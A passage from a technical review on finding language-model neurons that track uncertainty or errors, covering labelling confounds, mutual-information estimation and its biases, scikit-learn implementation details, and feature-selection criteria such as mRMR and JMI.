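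One can also change the information available to the model while keeping the question the same. Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages. This is good evidence against explanations based on the question alone. But the passage also makes the prompt longer, so an irrelevant passage of the same length would be a useful control.

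### When difficulty is the signal

The neuron in the example is useful for flagging likely errors in a mixture of questions because it identifies the hard ones. But a claim that the neuron registers the model's error on a particular question requires controlling for difficulty, which is then a confounder.

A question can be difficult for models in general, because the subject is obscure, or for this model in particular, because it lacks the fact. The second kind is close to the missing knowledge that researchers are looking for, so controlling for how often this model gets the question wrong would remove much of the signal. In the extreme case where a question's difficulty fully determines whether the answer is wrong, H(Y|Z) is zero and no neuron can have any conditional MI. The error rate of other models would be a better control, because it measures general difficulty without using this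 model's behaviour.

Output probability raises the same problem. A neuron might detect missing knowledge and make the model spread its probability over more tokens. Controlling for output probability would then lower the neuron's score because of this effect. A score of zero would show that the neuron adds no information beyond the output probabilities, but not that it is unrelated to uncertainty. It therefore makes sense to report scores with and without this control.

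### Leaving out unclear cases

Researchers often discard cases that are hard to label. This can make a neuron seem to track uncertainty better than it does, because those cases are usually the ones it separates worst.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 questions have clearly wrong answers, 300 have clearly right ones and 400 have borderline ones, half of them labelled as wrong. A neuron fires on 80% of the clearly wrong answers, 20% of the clearly right ones and half of the borderline ones, regardless of label. On all 1,000 questions, its AUROC is 0.68 and its MI is about 0.096 bits. Removing the borderline questions raises the AUROC to 0.80 and the MI to 0.278 bits, almost three times as high, without any change in the neuron.

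Ahdritz and colleagues measured this effect with a real probe. They trained it without a gap between the classes, putting the boundary at 1 bit of large-model entropy. Its AUROC was 0.83 and its accuracy was 76%. When they excluded test tokens with large-model entropy between 0.2 and 2 bits and rebalanced the classes, the same probe's AUROC rose to 0.89 and its accuracy to 84%. Near the boundary, the probe was right only about half the time.

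Discarding examples can also change what the label means. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of ten, it is about as uncertain as it can be about whether its next answer will be right. Studies of H-Neurons remove these cases by keeping only questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The label then distinguishes reliable knowledge from reliable failure, and some of the failures will be confident errors. The labels of Ji and colleagues may have a similar problem because they cover only the cases where all three scores agree.

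Selecting neurons on clear cases makes sense because wrong labels add noise to the ranking, but the test data should still include unclear cases. Derogar Odolou and colleagues excluded facts with both truthful and hallucinated answers when they selected neurons, but did not apply that filter to the TriviaQA questions they tested on. They removed only refusals and answers they could not label from the test set, about 4% of the 10,000 questions for Mistral-7B and less for the other two models.

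## Estimating mutual information from a finite sample

Once the answers are labeled, each neuron has N pairs, each containing its activation and the label for one question. MI depends on the unknown true probabilities behind those pairs, so researchers have to estimate it from the sample. Different estimators can rank the same neurons differently. Most give MI in nats, where the maximum for a two-class label is ln 2, or about 0.693.

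### Counting in bins

The simplest estimator divides the range of activations into bins and counts the right and wrong answers in each. It then uses the observed fractions as if they were the true probabilities:

I = Σ p̂(i,j) ln [p̂(i,j) / (p̂(i) p̂(j))].

Here p̂(i,j) is the fraction of questions that fall in bin i and have label j, p̂(i) is the fraction in bin i, and p̂(j) is the fraction with label j. Using these fractions in place of the true probabilities gives the plug-in estimate of mutual information.

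Plug-in estimates are usually too high. Suppose a model got half of 500 questions wrong, and a neuron's activation is unrelated to those errors. If the questions are sorted by activation into ten bins of 50, each bin should hold about 25 wrong answers, but by chance some will hold 21 and others 29. These differences make the estimate positive even though the true mutual information is zero. An excess and a shortage of wrong answers both raise the estimate, so they don't cancel out.

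With B bins and C classes, the average excess is about

(B − 1)(C − 1) / (2N) nats.

For ten bins, two classes and 500 questions, the bias is 9/1,000, or 0.009 nats (0.013 bits). A neuron that fires on 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones has a true MI of 0.029 bits, so the bias is nearly half as large as the true MI.

The formula follows from a result on entropy. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, shows that the plug-in entropy of a quantity with m possible values is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N). MI equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and these three entropies have B, C and B × C possible values. The error in the last term is the largest, and subtracting that term turns an underestimate into an overestimate. Adding up the errors gives (BC − B − C + 1)/(2N), which is the formula above. (Paninski's printed version ends in −1 instead of +1, apparently a misprint.)

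The Miller-Madow correction adds (m̂ − 1)/(2N) to each entropy, where m̂ is the number of values that occur in the sample. If every bin contains both right and wrong answers, this lowers the MI by (B − 1)(C − 1)/(2N). The reduction is then the same for all neurons with the same number of bins, so their ranking doesn't change. The correction can change the ranking when some neurons have more bins than others, or when some combinations of bin and label never occur.

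Shuffling the labels gives another estimate of the bias, because it destroys any real association. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* (2016) takes the average MI over 100 shuffles of each brain cell's data as the bias for that cell. Estimating the bias separately for each cell is useful when cells differ a lot in how often they fire.

The bias is occasionally negative. If a neuron fired on every wrong answer and no right ones, two of the four combinations would never occur, and Paninski's reasoning gives a bias of −1/(2N). Hardly any neuron is likely to separate the classes this cleanly, so in practice we can expect an upward bias. Averaging over many neurons or subjects reduces random error but leaves the bias in place (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026, *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*).

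Using fewer bins reduces the bias. Keeping the bias below a tenth of the 60/40 neuron's true MI requires about 2,200 questions with ten bins, but only about 250 with two. Fewer bins can also hide part of the signal, and two bins can miss a U-shaped relationship entirely.

No general rule gives the best number of bins. In *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, Ross (2014) tested binning on artificial data with a known MI. With 10,000 points, the best bin size was about 100 points for one distribution and about 600 for another. The MI estimate equals the label's full entropy if every point has its own bin, and zero if all points share one bin.

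### Neurons that fire or stay silent

Binning is easier when a neuron has only two states. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models from Meta whose feed-forward neurons use ReLU, and recorded only whether each activation was above zero. They then calculated the MI between firing and the token's position in the text, from 1 to T = 2,048:

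I = (1/T) Σ [f_pos ln(f_pos / f) + (1 − f_pos) ln((1 − f_pos) / (1 − f))].

Here f_pos is how often the neuron fires at a given position, f is how often it fires overall, and the sum runs over all positions. Each position has probability 1/T because every text had the full length. The first line of the derivation in the paper's appendix has 1/p(pos) where it should have p(pos), but the final formula is correct.

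Voita and colleagues selected neurons with an MI above 0.05. Many of these fired in certain ranges of positions and stayed silent in others. Some switched on and off several times over the text, which could leave them with almost no correlation with position. MI suits this task because the researchers did not know the shape of the pattern in advance.

The fixed cut-off tends to exclude neurons that rarely fire, because a neuron's MI cannot exceed the entropy of its firing. Suppose a neuron always fires at the first ten positions and never again. Position completely determines its behaviour, but its MI is only 0.031 nats (0.045 bits), so it would fall below the cut-off in either unit. Voita and colleagues began looking for positional neurons because they had noticed some that fire only at the first few positions. A ranking of uncertainty neurons can likewise place a neuron too low if it tracks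 uncertainty reliably but rarely fires.

Their calculation also needs a lot of text because it covers 2,048 positions. With ten texts, the plug-in bias would be about 0.05 nats, so a typical unrelated neuron that fired reasonably often would score around the cut-off. Most of their analyses used more than 5 million tokens, and the formula gives a bias of about 0.0002 nats for that much text.

### Using distances between points

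Gated neurons' activations are seldom exactly zero, and hidden-state dimensions also vary continuously. Researchers can still bin these values, but nearest-neighbour estimators don't require choosing bins. The standard one comes from *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004), which Ji and colleagues cite for their ranking.

It applies to two continuous quantities, such as a neuron's activation and the model's next-token entropy. Plot each question as a point, with activation on the horizontal axis and entropy on the vertical axis. For each point:

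1. Find its k-th nearest neighbour, taking the distance between two points to be the larger of their horizontal and vertical distances.
2. Count the other points that are closer than this horizontally, whatever their vertical position. Call this number n_x.
3. Count the other points that are closer than this vertically, and call this number n_y.

The estimate is

I = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

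The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. For whole numbers, it starts at ψ(1) ≈ −0.577 and follows the rule ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x. Kraskov and colleagues use it because the average logarithm of the probability that a point falls within the k-th neighbour's distance is exactly ψ(k) − ψ(N). Plain logarithms would be inaccurate for small counts.

If we replace ψ with a logarithm, each point contributes roughly ln [kN / (n_x n_y)]. The ratio in brackets compares the number of points that are close in both quantities with the number expected if the quantities were unrelated. With 1,000 points and k = 3, a point whose n_x and n_y are both about 55 has a ratio close to 1 and contributes almost nothing. If both are 20, the ratio is 7.5 and the point contributes about 2 nats, because points with similar activations also tend to have similar entropies.

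In simulations, Kraskov and colleagues found no systematic error in their estimates when the two variables were independent. They could not prove this, so they offer it as a conjecture. If it holds, it is an advantage over plug-in estimates for ranking neurons, since most neurons probably have little or no relation to the label. Individual estimates still vary around zero, so some unrelated neurons will get positive scores.

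The method depends on the scale of the data. Taking logarithms leaves the true MI unchanged but can alter the estimate, because it changes which points are close together. Kraskov and colleagues report that their method failed on one very skewed distribution but gave excellent results after they took logarithms. This could matter for neurons whose activations are usually near zero but sometimes very large.

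### An estimator for two classes

A right/wrong label has no natural distance between its values. If a researcher codes the labels as 0 and 1, an activation gap of 0.5 is smaller than the gap between labels, but multiplying the activations by ten makes it larger. This rescaling could change a point's nearest neighbours and the estimated MI.

Ross's estimator solves this by looking for neighbours only along the activation axis. For each question, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest activation with the same label. It then counts the number m of other questions, with either label, within that distance, including the k-th neighbour itself. The estimate is

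I = ψ(N) − average ψ(N_c) + ψ(k) − average ψ(m),

where N_c is the number of questions with the same label as the one in question. If a neuron separates right and wrong answers well, a question's neighbours mostly share its label, so m stays close to k and the estimate is high. If the classes are mixed together, m grows and the estimate falls.

Here is the calculation for eight questions, four per class, with k = 1:

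| Activation | Label | Nearest with same label | Distance | m | ψ(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.577 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.577 |
| 7 | Right | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.423 |
| 10 | Wrong | 12 | 2 | 1 | −0.577 |
| 12 | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 1 | −0.577 |
| 15 | Right | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1.506 |
| 19 | Wrong | 21 | 2 | 1 | −0.577 |
| 21 | Wrong | 19 | 2 | 1 | −0.577 |

The right answer at 15 sits among the wrong ones. Its nearest right answer is at 7, and all four wrong answers are at least as close, so m is 5. The average of the last column is −0.192. Since ψ(8) = 2.016 and ψ(4) = 1.256, the estimate is

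2.016 − 1.256 − 0.577 + 0.192 ≈ 0.37 nats,

or about 0.54 bits.

Eight questions are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the neuron had separated the classes perfectly, with m = 1 throughout, the estimate would have been 0.76 nats, above the 0.693-nat maximum for a two-class label. If right and wrong answers had alternated along the same eight activations, the estimate would have been −0.62 nats, although true MI is never negative. Both errors shrink with more data. With 1,000 questions, perfect separation gives 0.694 nats.

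Whether Ji and colleagues used Ross's formula or the 2004 formula of Kraskov and colleagues may not matter. If the two label values are far enough apart, a point's nearest neighbours in the plot always share its label. Then n_y + 1 is the size of the point's class, n_x + 1 equals m, and the two formulas give the same number. Applying the 2004 method to a right/wrong label is therefore harmless if the activations are on a suitable scale and the code handles tied labels correctly.

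### What scikit-learn does

The function *mutual_info_classif* in the Python library scikit-learn can calculate these scores. It uses Ross's estimator for continuous activations, with k = 3 by default, and returns the result in nats. Several details of its implementation can affect a ranking.

It first adds random noise to the activations, about 10⁻¹⁰ of their typical size, to break ties. The noise matters most for neurons that are often exactly zero. Suppose a neuron is zero on 490 of 500 questions, and half of the 500 answers are right. Without noise, each zero would be at distance 0 from 489 others, so m would be 489 even though k is 3. Each of these 490 questions would contribute about −4.6 nats, and the estimate would be far below zero however informative the other ten activations were. *A New Mutual Information Estimator for Continuous Censored Variables* describes another solution,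 which lets k vary for points with tied neighbours.

Because the noise is random, neurons with nearly equal scores may swap ranks between runs. Setting `random_state` makes the order repeatable but no more meaningful. Repeating the ranking with several random states would be more informative, because it would show which neurons stay near the top.

Scikit-learn also replaces negative estimates with zero. In the documentation's example, which has 100 data points, six of the ten features score exactly zero. Replacing negative estimates does not affect the order of the top neurons, but it biases averages upward. If the estimates for an unrelated neuron vary evenly around zero, replacing the negative ones makes their average positive. This bias affects analyses that control for difficulty or topic by estimating MI within each group of questions and averaging the results. The estimates from before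 the replacement would be better for this, but the function doesn't return them.

Increasing k reduces random error but can increase systematic error. Kraskov and colleagues recommend a k of 2 to 4 for most purposes, but much larger values, up to about half the sample, for testing whether two quantities are independent. Searching for neurons weakly related to error is more like testing for independence, so the default of 3 may give noisier estimates than necessary. However, their advice is for two continuous quantities, and a large k could blur a narrow peak or the middle of a U-shape.

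Changing k can also shift some scores relative to others. One scikit-learn test, in *test_mutual_info*, uses 1,000 points with two continuous features and one binary feature, and checks that the continuous features score higher with k = 5, 7 or 9 than with k = 3. The binary feature's score is computed from counts, so k doesn't affect it. A ranking that mixes continuous and binary neurons therefore depends partly on k, which is a good reason to measure all neurons in the same way.

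The most serious mistake would be to store the activations as a sparse matrix, a format that saves memory by storing only the non-zero entries. By default, the code in scikit-learn's *_mutual_info.py* assumes that a sparse matrix contains discrete categories, so every distinct activation becomes its own bin. A neuron might fire on 200 of 1,000 questions, with a different value each time and no relation to error. If half the answers are wrong, each of those 200 values appears to predict its label perfectly, and the neuron scores 0.2 bits (0.139 nats). A neuron that fires twice as often would score twice as much, so the scores would rank neurons by how often they fire rather than by how well they track uncertainty. The documentation warns that treating continuous values as discrete usually gives incorrect results.

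### When the estimates mislead

With ten bins and only 50 questions, the plug-in bias is about 0.09 nats, more than four times the true MI of the 60/40 neuron. One can check for this bias by recalculating the score on random halves of the data. The bias roughly doubles when N is halved, so a clear rise in the average score suggests that much of the original score was bias.

Unbalanced classes make MI harder to estimate even in larger samples. If the model gets only 10% of 500 questions wrong, the bias with ten bins is still about 0.013 bits, but the true MI of the 60/40 neuron falls to 0.011 bits, which is less than the bias. Ross's estimator has a related problem because wrong answers are sparse along the activation axis. For an unrelated neuron, the distance to the third-nearest wrong answer spans about 30 questions, while the distance to the third-nearest right answer spans three or four.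 The estimate therefore has much lower resolution around the wrong answers, which are usually the ones of interest.

All these formulas assume that the N pairs are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. Suppose a researcher takes 100 tokens from each of 50 answers and gives every token the label of its answer. With N = 5,000, the bias formula gives a bias of 0.0009 nats. But if the neuron's activation barely changes within an answer, there are effectively only 50 independent observations, and the bias is about 0.09 nats.

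The nearest-neighbour estimators can do even worse. If each answer has a slightly different activation level, a token's nearest neighbours all come from the same answer and share its label. Then m equals k almost everywhere, and Ross's formula gives about 0.693 nats, the maximum score, to a neuron with no relation to error. Using one value per answer, such as the average activation, avoids this. Ji and colleagues took a single token from each query, so their ranking does not have this problem, though queries about the same passage could still resemble one another.

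Neurons that are mostly zero are difficult for any estimator. Suppose a neuron fires on only five of 500 questions, and the model got all five wrong. If half of all answers are wrong, the neuron's plug-in MI is 0.007 nats, which is less than the 0.009 nats that an unrelated neuron gets on average with ten bins. The neuron could be a reliable sign of a rare kind of error, or the pattern could be a coincidence, since an unrelated neuron that fires five times has a 1 in 32 chance of firing only on wrong answers. More data would help to settle this, but a different estimator would not. Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons never fired at all on a sample of over 20 million tokens.

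Bias corrections are also less reliable for sparse activity. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* (2022) compares several of them on simulated brain cells. The uncorrected estimates were too high by 0.26 bits per spike on average. One correction left them 0.21 too low, and another left them 0.18 too high. Two newer methods came within about 0.05. The units and firing patterns differ from those of language models, but the results are a reason to choose a correction carefully.

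### Theoretical limits

There are also limits that no estimator can avoid. The best known is in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018), which considers methods that give a lower bound on MI and are right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. It proves that with N ≥ 50 samples, such a bound will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time, even if the true MI is much larger.

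The proof uses the fact that a sample may contain no repeated values. If all N observations are different, it is hard to tell whether there are a few times N² possible values or vastly more. The entropy could be only about 2 ln N in the first case but enormous in the second, so a lower bound that must hold in both cases cannot exceed about 2 ln N.

Under this limit, guaranteeing an MI of 100 bits would take roughly 10¹⁴ samples. But the limit has no practical effect for a single neuron and a right/wrong label, because their MI cannot exceed 0.693 nats and the limit with 500 questions is about 17.4 nats.

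Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data*, cite the more general result that no estimator works well for every distribution. For one neuron, this mostly means assuming that the error rate changes fairly smoothly with the activation. If it jumped up and down between very close activations, any method that groups nearby values would miss the pattern. The assumption seems reasonable, and plotting the error rate against the activation for the top neurons would reveal the larger departures from it.

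Paninski's results matter more for neuron selection. He shows that the usual estimators remain biased even with unlimited data if the number of bins grows in proportion to the sample size. The standard corrections do not solve this. With far fewer samples than bins, the Miller-Madow correction removes only about half a nat of bias from the entropy estimate for evenly spread data. The jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with each observation left out in turn, removes about one nat. The estimates also vary little between samples in this setting, so they can look precise even when they are far from the true value.

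One neuron with ten bins and a two-class label has only 20 combinations, which 500 questions cover well. Two neurons read together have 200 combinations, and three have 2,000. For an unrelated pair, the bias formula gives about 0.099 nats for the joint MI, compared with 0.009 for each neuron alone. The pair would appear to carry about 0.08 nats of synergy, which is information available only from reading both neurons together, when there is none. In simulations, Lorenz and colleagues likewise find that estimates of synergy are far more biased than estimates of redundancy. With three neurons, there are more combinations than questions, and the corrections become unreliable.

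## From scores to a selected set of neurons

The simplest way to choose a set is to keep the k neurons with the highest MI estimates, as Ji and colleagues did with k = 8. In *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) call this mutual information maximisation. They say it is usually justified by the fact that MI gives upper and lower bounds on the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. But top-k ranking scores each neuron as if it were independent of the others, which ignores the dependencies between neurons in a language model.

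The ranking also doesn't determine k. Durrani and colleagues rank hidden-state dimensions by probe weights, then add them from the top of the list, 1% at a time, until a probe using the selected dimensions comes within 1% of the accuracy of a probe using all of them. The same procedure would work for a ranking by MI.

### Near-copies and hidden pairs

Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, and neuron A fires on 400 of the wrong answers and 100 of the right ones. Its MI with error is about 0.278 bits. Nine other neurons each match A on a random 95% of questions, so each fires on about 385 wrong answers and 115 right ones, which gives an MI of 0.222 bits. The next neuron on the list, C, fires on 350 wrong answers and 150 right ones, for 0.119 bits. C fires independently of A both among the wrong answers and among the right ones.

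The top ten are then A and its nine copies. Reading all ten would give no more information about error than reading A alone, because the copies differ from A only by noise. Reading A and C together would give 0.355 bits. Readers might also mistake the list for ten separate uncertainty neurons.

Top-k ranking also misses neurons that are informative only in combination. Suppose neurons P and Q each fire on half of the questions, independently, and the answer is wrong when exactly one of them fires and right otherwise (an exclusive-or). The error rate is 50% whether or not P fires, and likewise for Q, so each has an MI of zero with the label. Together they determine the label, so their joint MI with it is 1 bit. Finding such pairs by brute force among 348,160 neurons would take about 61 billion joint estimates, and bias in those estimates would make many unrelated pairs appear to have some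 synergy.

An exact exclusive-or is probably rare in a language model, but milder cases could occur. For example, one neuron's activation might be the sum of an error signal and the question's length, while a second neuron tracks only the length. If length is unrelated to error, the second neuron has an MI of zero with error, but subtracting its activation from the first neuron's would still leave a cleaner error signal.

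### Scoring what a neuron adds

An alternative is to score each neuron by what it adds to the neurons already chosen. The chain rule for mutual information makes this precise:

I(A,X;Y) = I(A;Y) + I(X;Y|A).

The information in a pair of neurons is the MI of the first plus the conditional MI of the second given the first. The rule extends to any number of neurons, with each conditioned on all those before it. Greedy selection starts with the highest-scoring neuron, then repeatedly adds the neuron with the largest conditional MI given those already selected.

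Take A, one of its copies (B) and C. A has the highest MI, so it comes first. The scores for the second place, in bits, are:

| Candidate | MI with error | MI with A | Gain given A | Joint MI with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.222 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.278 |
| C | 0.119 | 0.042 | 0.077 | 0.355 |

Top-k ranking would choose B, but greedy selection chooses C. The best score built from A and B has an AUROC of 0.80, the same as A alone, while the best score from A and C reaches 0.864. Both pairs have the same accuracy, 80%, because the best guess is still "wrong" whenever A fires, whatever C does.

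Greedy selection can still miss an exclusive-or. P and Q each score zero alone, and either adds a full bit only once the other is in the set, so the algorithm picks neither unless it runs out of better candidates. The example also shows that the best pair need not include the best single neuron, so a single ordering of neurons can't be relied on to give the best set of every size.

Conditioning on a large set is impractical because of the amount of data it needs. Ten neurons with ten bins each and a two-class label have 20 billion combinations. Most practical criteria therefore consider neurons only in pairs, using an identity that breaks the gain into three parts:

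I(X;Y|A) = I(X;Y) − I(X;A) + I(X;A|Y).

The first part is the neuron's relevance to the label. The second is the information the neuron shares with A, and the third is the information they share among questions with the same label. The criteria differ mainly in which parts they keep.

Battiti's 1994 criterion, mutual information feature selection, sums the candidate's MI with each neuron already chosen and subtracts that sum multiplied by β, a constant the researcher sets. Minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which Peng and colleagues published in 2005, subtracts the average instead, which keeps the penalty from growing as the set gets larger. Both criteria leave out the third part.

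In the example, mRMR gives C a score of 0.119 − 0.042 = 0.077 bits, which equals its true gain because the third part is zero. B gets 0.222 − 0.714 = −0.492 bits, although its true gain is zero. mRMR still correctly prefers C to B, but it would wrongly give a negative score to the neuron that tracks question length, because that neuron has zero relevance and shares a lot of information with its partner. The pair is more informative than either neuron alone.

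Joint mutual information (JMI) keeps all three parts. It scores a candidate by adding up its joint MI with the label over pairs made of the candidate and each neuron already chosen:

J(X) = Σ I(X,X_j;Y).

This would credit the length neuron once its partner is in the set, and Q once P is in the set. It would still miss information that appears only when three or more neurons are read together.

Brown and colleagues list 17 criteria of this kind published between 1992 and 2011, most of them designed by hand. They show that the common ones approximate the same objective, which is to maximise the probability that a classifier gives to the correct labels. With enough data, the average negative logarithm of this probability is the sum of three terms:

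- how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones, given the selected features;
- the conditional MI between the label and the features left out, given those selected;
- the uncertainty about the label that would remain even with every feature.

The last term is fixed. If we choose the classifier later, selecting features means minimising the middle term, which by the chain rule is the same as maximising the MI between the selected set and the label. In experiments, Brown and colleagues found that JMI gave the best balance of accuracy, stability and flexibility with small samples.

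Leaving the classifier for later is a problem if the classifier is a linear probe, because a linear probe cannot use a U-shaped neuron on its own. The first term would then stay large no matter how high the neuron's MI is.

Pairwise criteria also take a lot of computation at this scale. To choose 50 neurons out of 348,160, mRMR needs about 17 million estimates of MI between pairs of neurons, and JMI needs as many joint estimates. Binning makes each estimate fast, and FEAST, a toolbox that implements several of these criteria, requires discrete inputs anyway. NeuroX, a toolkit for neuron analysis, has a filter that takes less computation. It groups neurons with correlated activations and keeps one at random from each group. With the default settings, it should group A and B, which have a correlation of 0.9, and keep C separate. But the filter doesn't use the label, so it could keep B and discard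 A.

Removing copies makes sense for predicting errors from a few neurons. It is less helpful for deciding whether the signal is localised, because it hides the neurons that could replace the chosen ones. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparse probes can miss important neurons for this reason. They suggest removing the selected neurons and searching again, which is called iterative pruning. If the second search did as well as the first, that would suggest the signal is distributed.

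### Other rankings

The main alternatives to MI are simpler to compute or take combinations of neurons into account.

The mean difference is the gap between a neuron's average activation on wrong answers and on right ones. Computing it takes a single pass through the data. But a neuron whose activations are 100 times larger gets a score 100 times higher, even if it separates the classes no better. The F-statistic avoids this by dividing the variation between the classes by the variation within them.

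Single-neuron AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so scale and outliers have no effect. The researcher should rank neurons by how far their AUROC is from 0.5, since a neuron with an AUROC of 0.2 is as informative as one with 0.8. Computing it requires one sort per neuron.

L1-penalised logistic regression trains one probe on all the neurons, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the researcher ranks neurons by the size of the weights that remain. The method can find the length neuron, since a negative weight on it improves the prediction. It also tends to keep only one of several nearly identical neurons, but small changes in the data can alter which one. Training the probe requires all the activations together, which take up about 14 gigabytes for 10,000 questions and 348,160 neurons at four bytes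 per activation. The activations should also be on a common scale, because the penalty otherwise favours neurons with large activations.

| Ranking | U-shaped neuron | Near-copies | Neurons informative only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Missed | All rank highly | Missed |
| Single-neuron AUROC | Missed | All rank highly | Missed |
| Single-neuron MI | Found | All rank highly | Missed |
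| L1 logistic regression | Missed | Usually one kept | Found if a weighted sum reveals them |

MI is therefore the best choice if many neurons have a U-shaped or otherwise irregular relation to error. If most informative neurons simply rise or fall with error, AUROC should find mostly the same neurons with less computation.

### How MI performed in sparse probing

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues compared several of these rankings on feed-forward neurons in seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They tested over 100 features of text, such as whether a passage is in French or a word is a verb. For each feature and layer, each method chose up to eight neurons, and a new logistic regression predicted the feature from those neurons. The table gives the average F1 score (from 0 to 1) on held-out data for the best layer.

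| Ranking | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| MI | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best set of k neurons, with a one-minute time limit. For a single neuron, MI did as well as the mean difference but took about 100 times as long. With two or more neurons, MI did worse than every method except random selection, though the gaps were small. L1 regression was the weakest non-random method with one neuron and the best with eight. This pattern would be expected if ranking neurons by their individual scores selected overlapping ones.

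However, the comparison could not show MI's main advantage. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first reduced each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference (50 for optimal sparse probing). A U-shaped neuron has little or no mean difference, so this filter could remove it before they calculated MI. The filter kept half of each layer in the smallest model but only a sixteenth in the largest. Even if such a neuron had passed the filter, logistic regression could not have used it well without other neurons. The results show that MI adds little for neurons that a mean difference can already find.

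If the run time of MI without the filter grows in proportion to the number of neurons, ranking all 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B would take about three hours, compared with less than two minutes for the mean difference. A single run is practical, and the work is easy to split between processors, but repeating the ranking hundreds of times to check it against chance would be much harder.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference when speed matters most. They also suggest using a fast method to find promising neurons, then a more careful one to refine the choice. Their experience suggests that the fast stage should not discard too many neurons when the label is for uncertainty.

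The result most relevant to uncertainty is one of their few negative ones. They looked for a "falsehood" neuron using CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, and found none. Probes with few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They think the probe detected a pattern of confusion at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself. The statements were supplied to the model, so the result does not directly concern errors in its own answers. Still, there may be no single good neuron for error, even if the same ranking method finds one for French.

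### Separating the ranking from the probe

Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons and measuring the probe's accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that this accuracy can be misleading because it depends on the probe as well as the neurons.

They compared three ways of ranking hidden-state dimensions. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second used a Gaussian probe, which assumes that activations follow bell curves and adds whichever dimension most improves its predictions. The third, which they call Probeless, used the mean difference between classes. They added the reverse of each ranking and a random order, then tested all seven rankings with both probes. The task was to predict grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in nine languages, from three layers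 of the multilingual models M-BERT and XLM-R. This gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer for each model.

In almost half of the combinations, all three rankings beat the random order, and the random order beat the reversed rankings, as expected, regardless of the probe. In the rest, a strong probe could do well despite a bad ranking. The Gaussian probe sometimes did better with random or even bottom-ranked dimensions than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked ones. In other cases, the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian one.

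Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov checked for this by giving each word a random label and training the probes to predict it. A probe that predicts these labels well can memorise which label goes with each word, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the activations. The linear probe memorised less than the Gaussian probe once the sets of neurons were large enough.

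To compare rankings fairly, we therefore need to use the same probe for all of them. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking for small sets of neurons and with its own ranking for large ones. Gurnee and colleagues also used one type of probe throughout, so this objection doesn't apply to their table, although a linear probe may still favour rankings that look for linear signals. For uncertainty neurons, a useful minimum would be to run the same probe on top-ranked, random and bottom-ranked neurons.

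### How far rankings agree

Another option is to avoid probes and check whether different methods choose the same neurons. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues did this for six rankings, which did not include MI, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023). They assumed that neurons found by several methods are more informative. They used hidden-state dimensions from BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, with 768 in each layer, and looked at the top 10, 30 and 50 for linguistic labels such as parts of speech.

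Their abstract reports that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but only some pairs do. In the first layer of BERT, the mean difference shared 66% with a probe that combines L1 and squared-weight (L2) penalties, and 55% with an L1 probe. The L1 and combined probes overlapped by up to 64%. A probe with only the L2 penalty shared at most 29% with any other method, and the Gaussian ranking overlapped little with any of them. Random selections overlapped by less than 3%.

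The mean difference agreed most with the other methods. Its average overlap with them, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.269. For two lists of 50, that is about 21 shared neurons.

Agreement is only indirect evidence of quality, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Three of the six methods are versions of the same linear probe, and similar methods can raise each other's scores. A method that finds useful neurons the others miss gets a low score. Fan and colleagues consider this more theoretical than practical, but it should occur if MI found many U-shaped neurons.

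When many different subsets of neurons carry the same information, two methods can both choose informative neurons and still show low agreement. In a separate test on parts of speech in BERT, the L2 probe's top 30 dimensions gave a classifier an accuracy of 95%, compared with 92% for the mean difference and 81% for random dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the figures were 98%, 96% and 92%. The evaluation probably favoured the L2 probe because both used a linear classifier. But the high accuracy of random dimensions fits Durrani and colleagues' finding that many different subsets of neurons carry the same linguistic information.

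### Information the model uses

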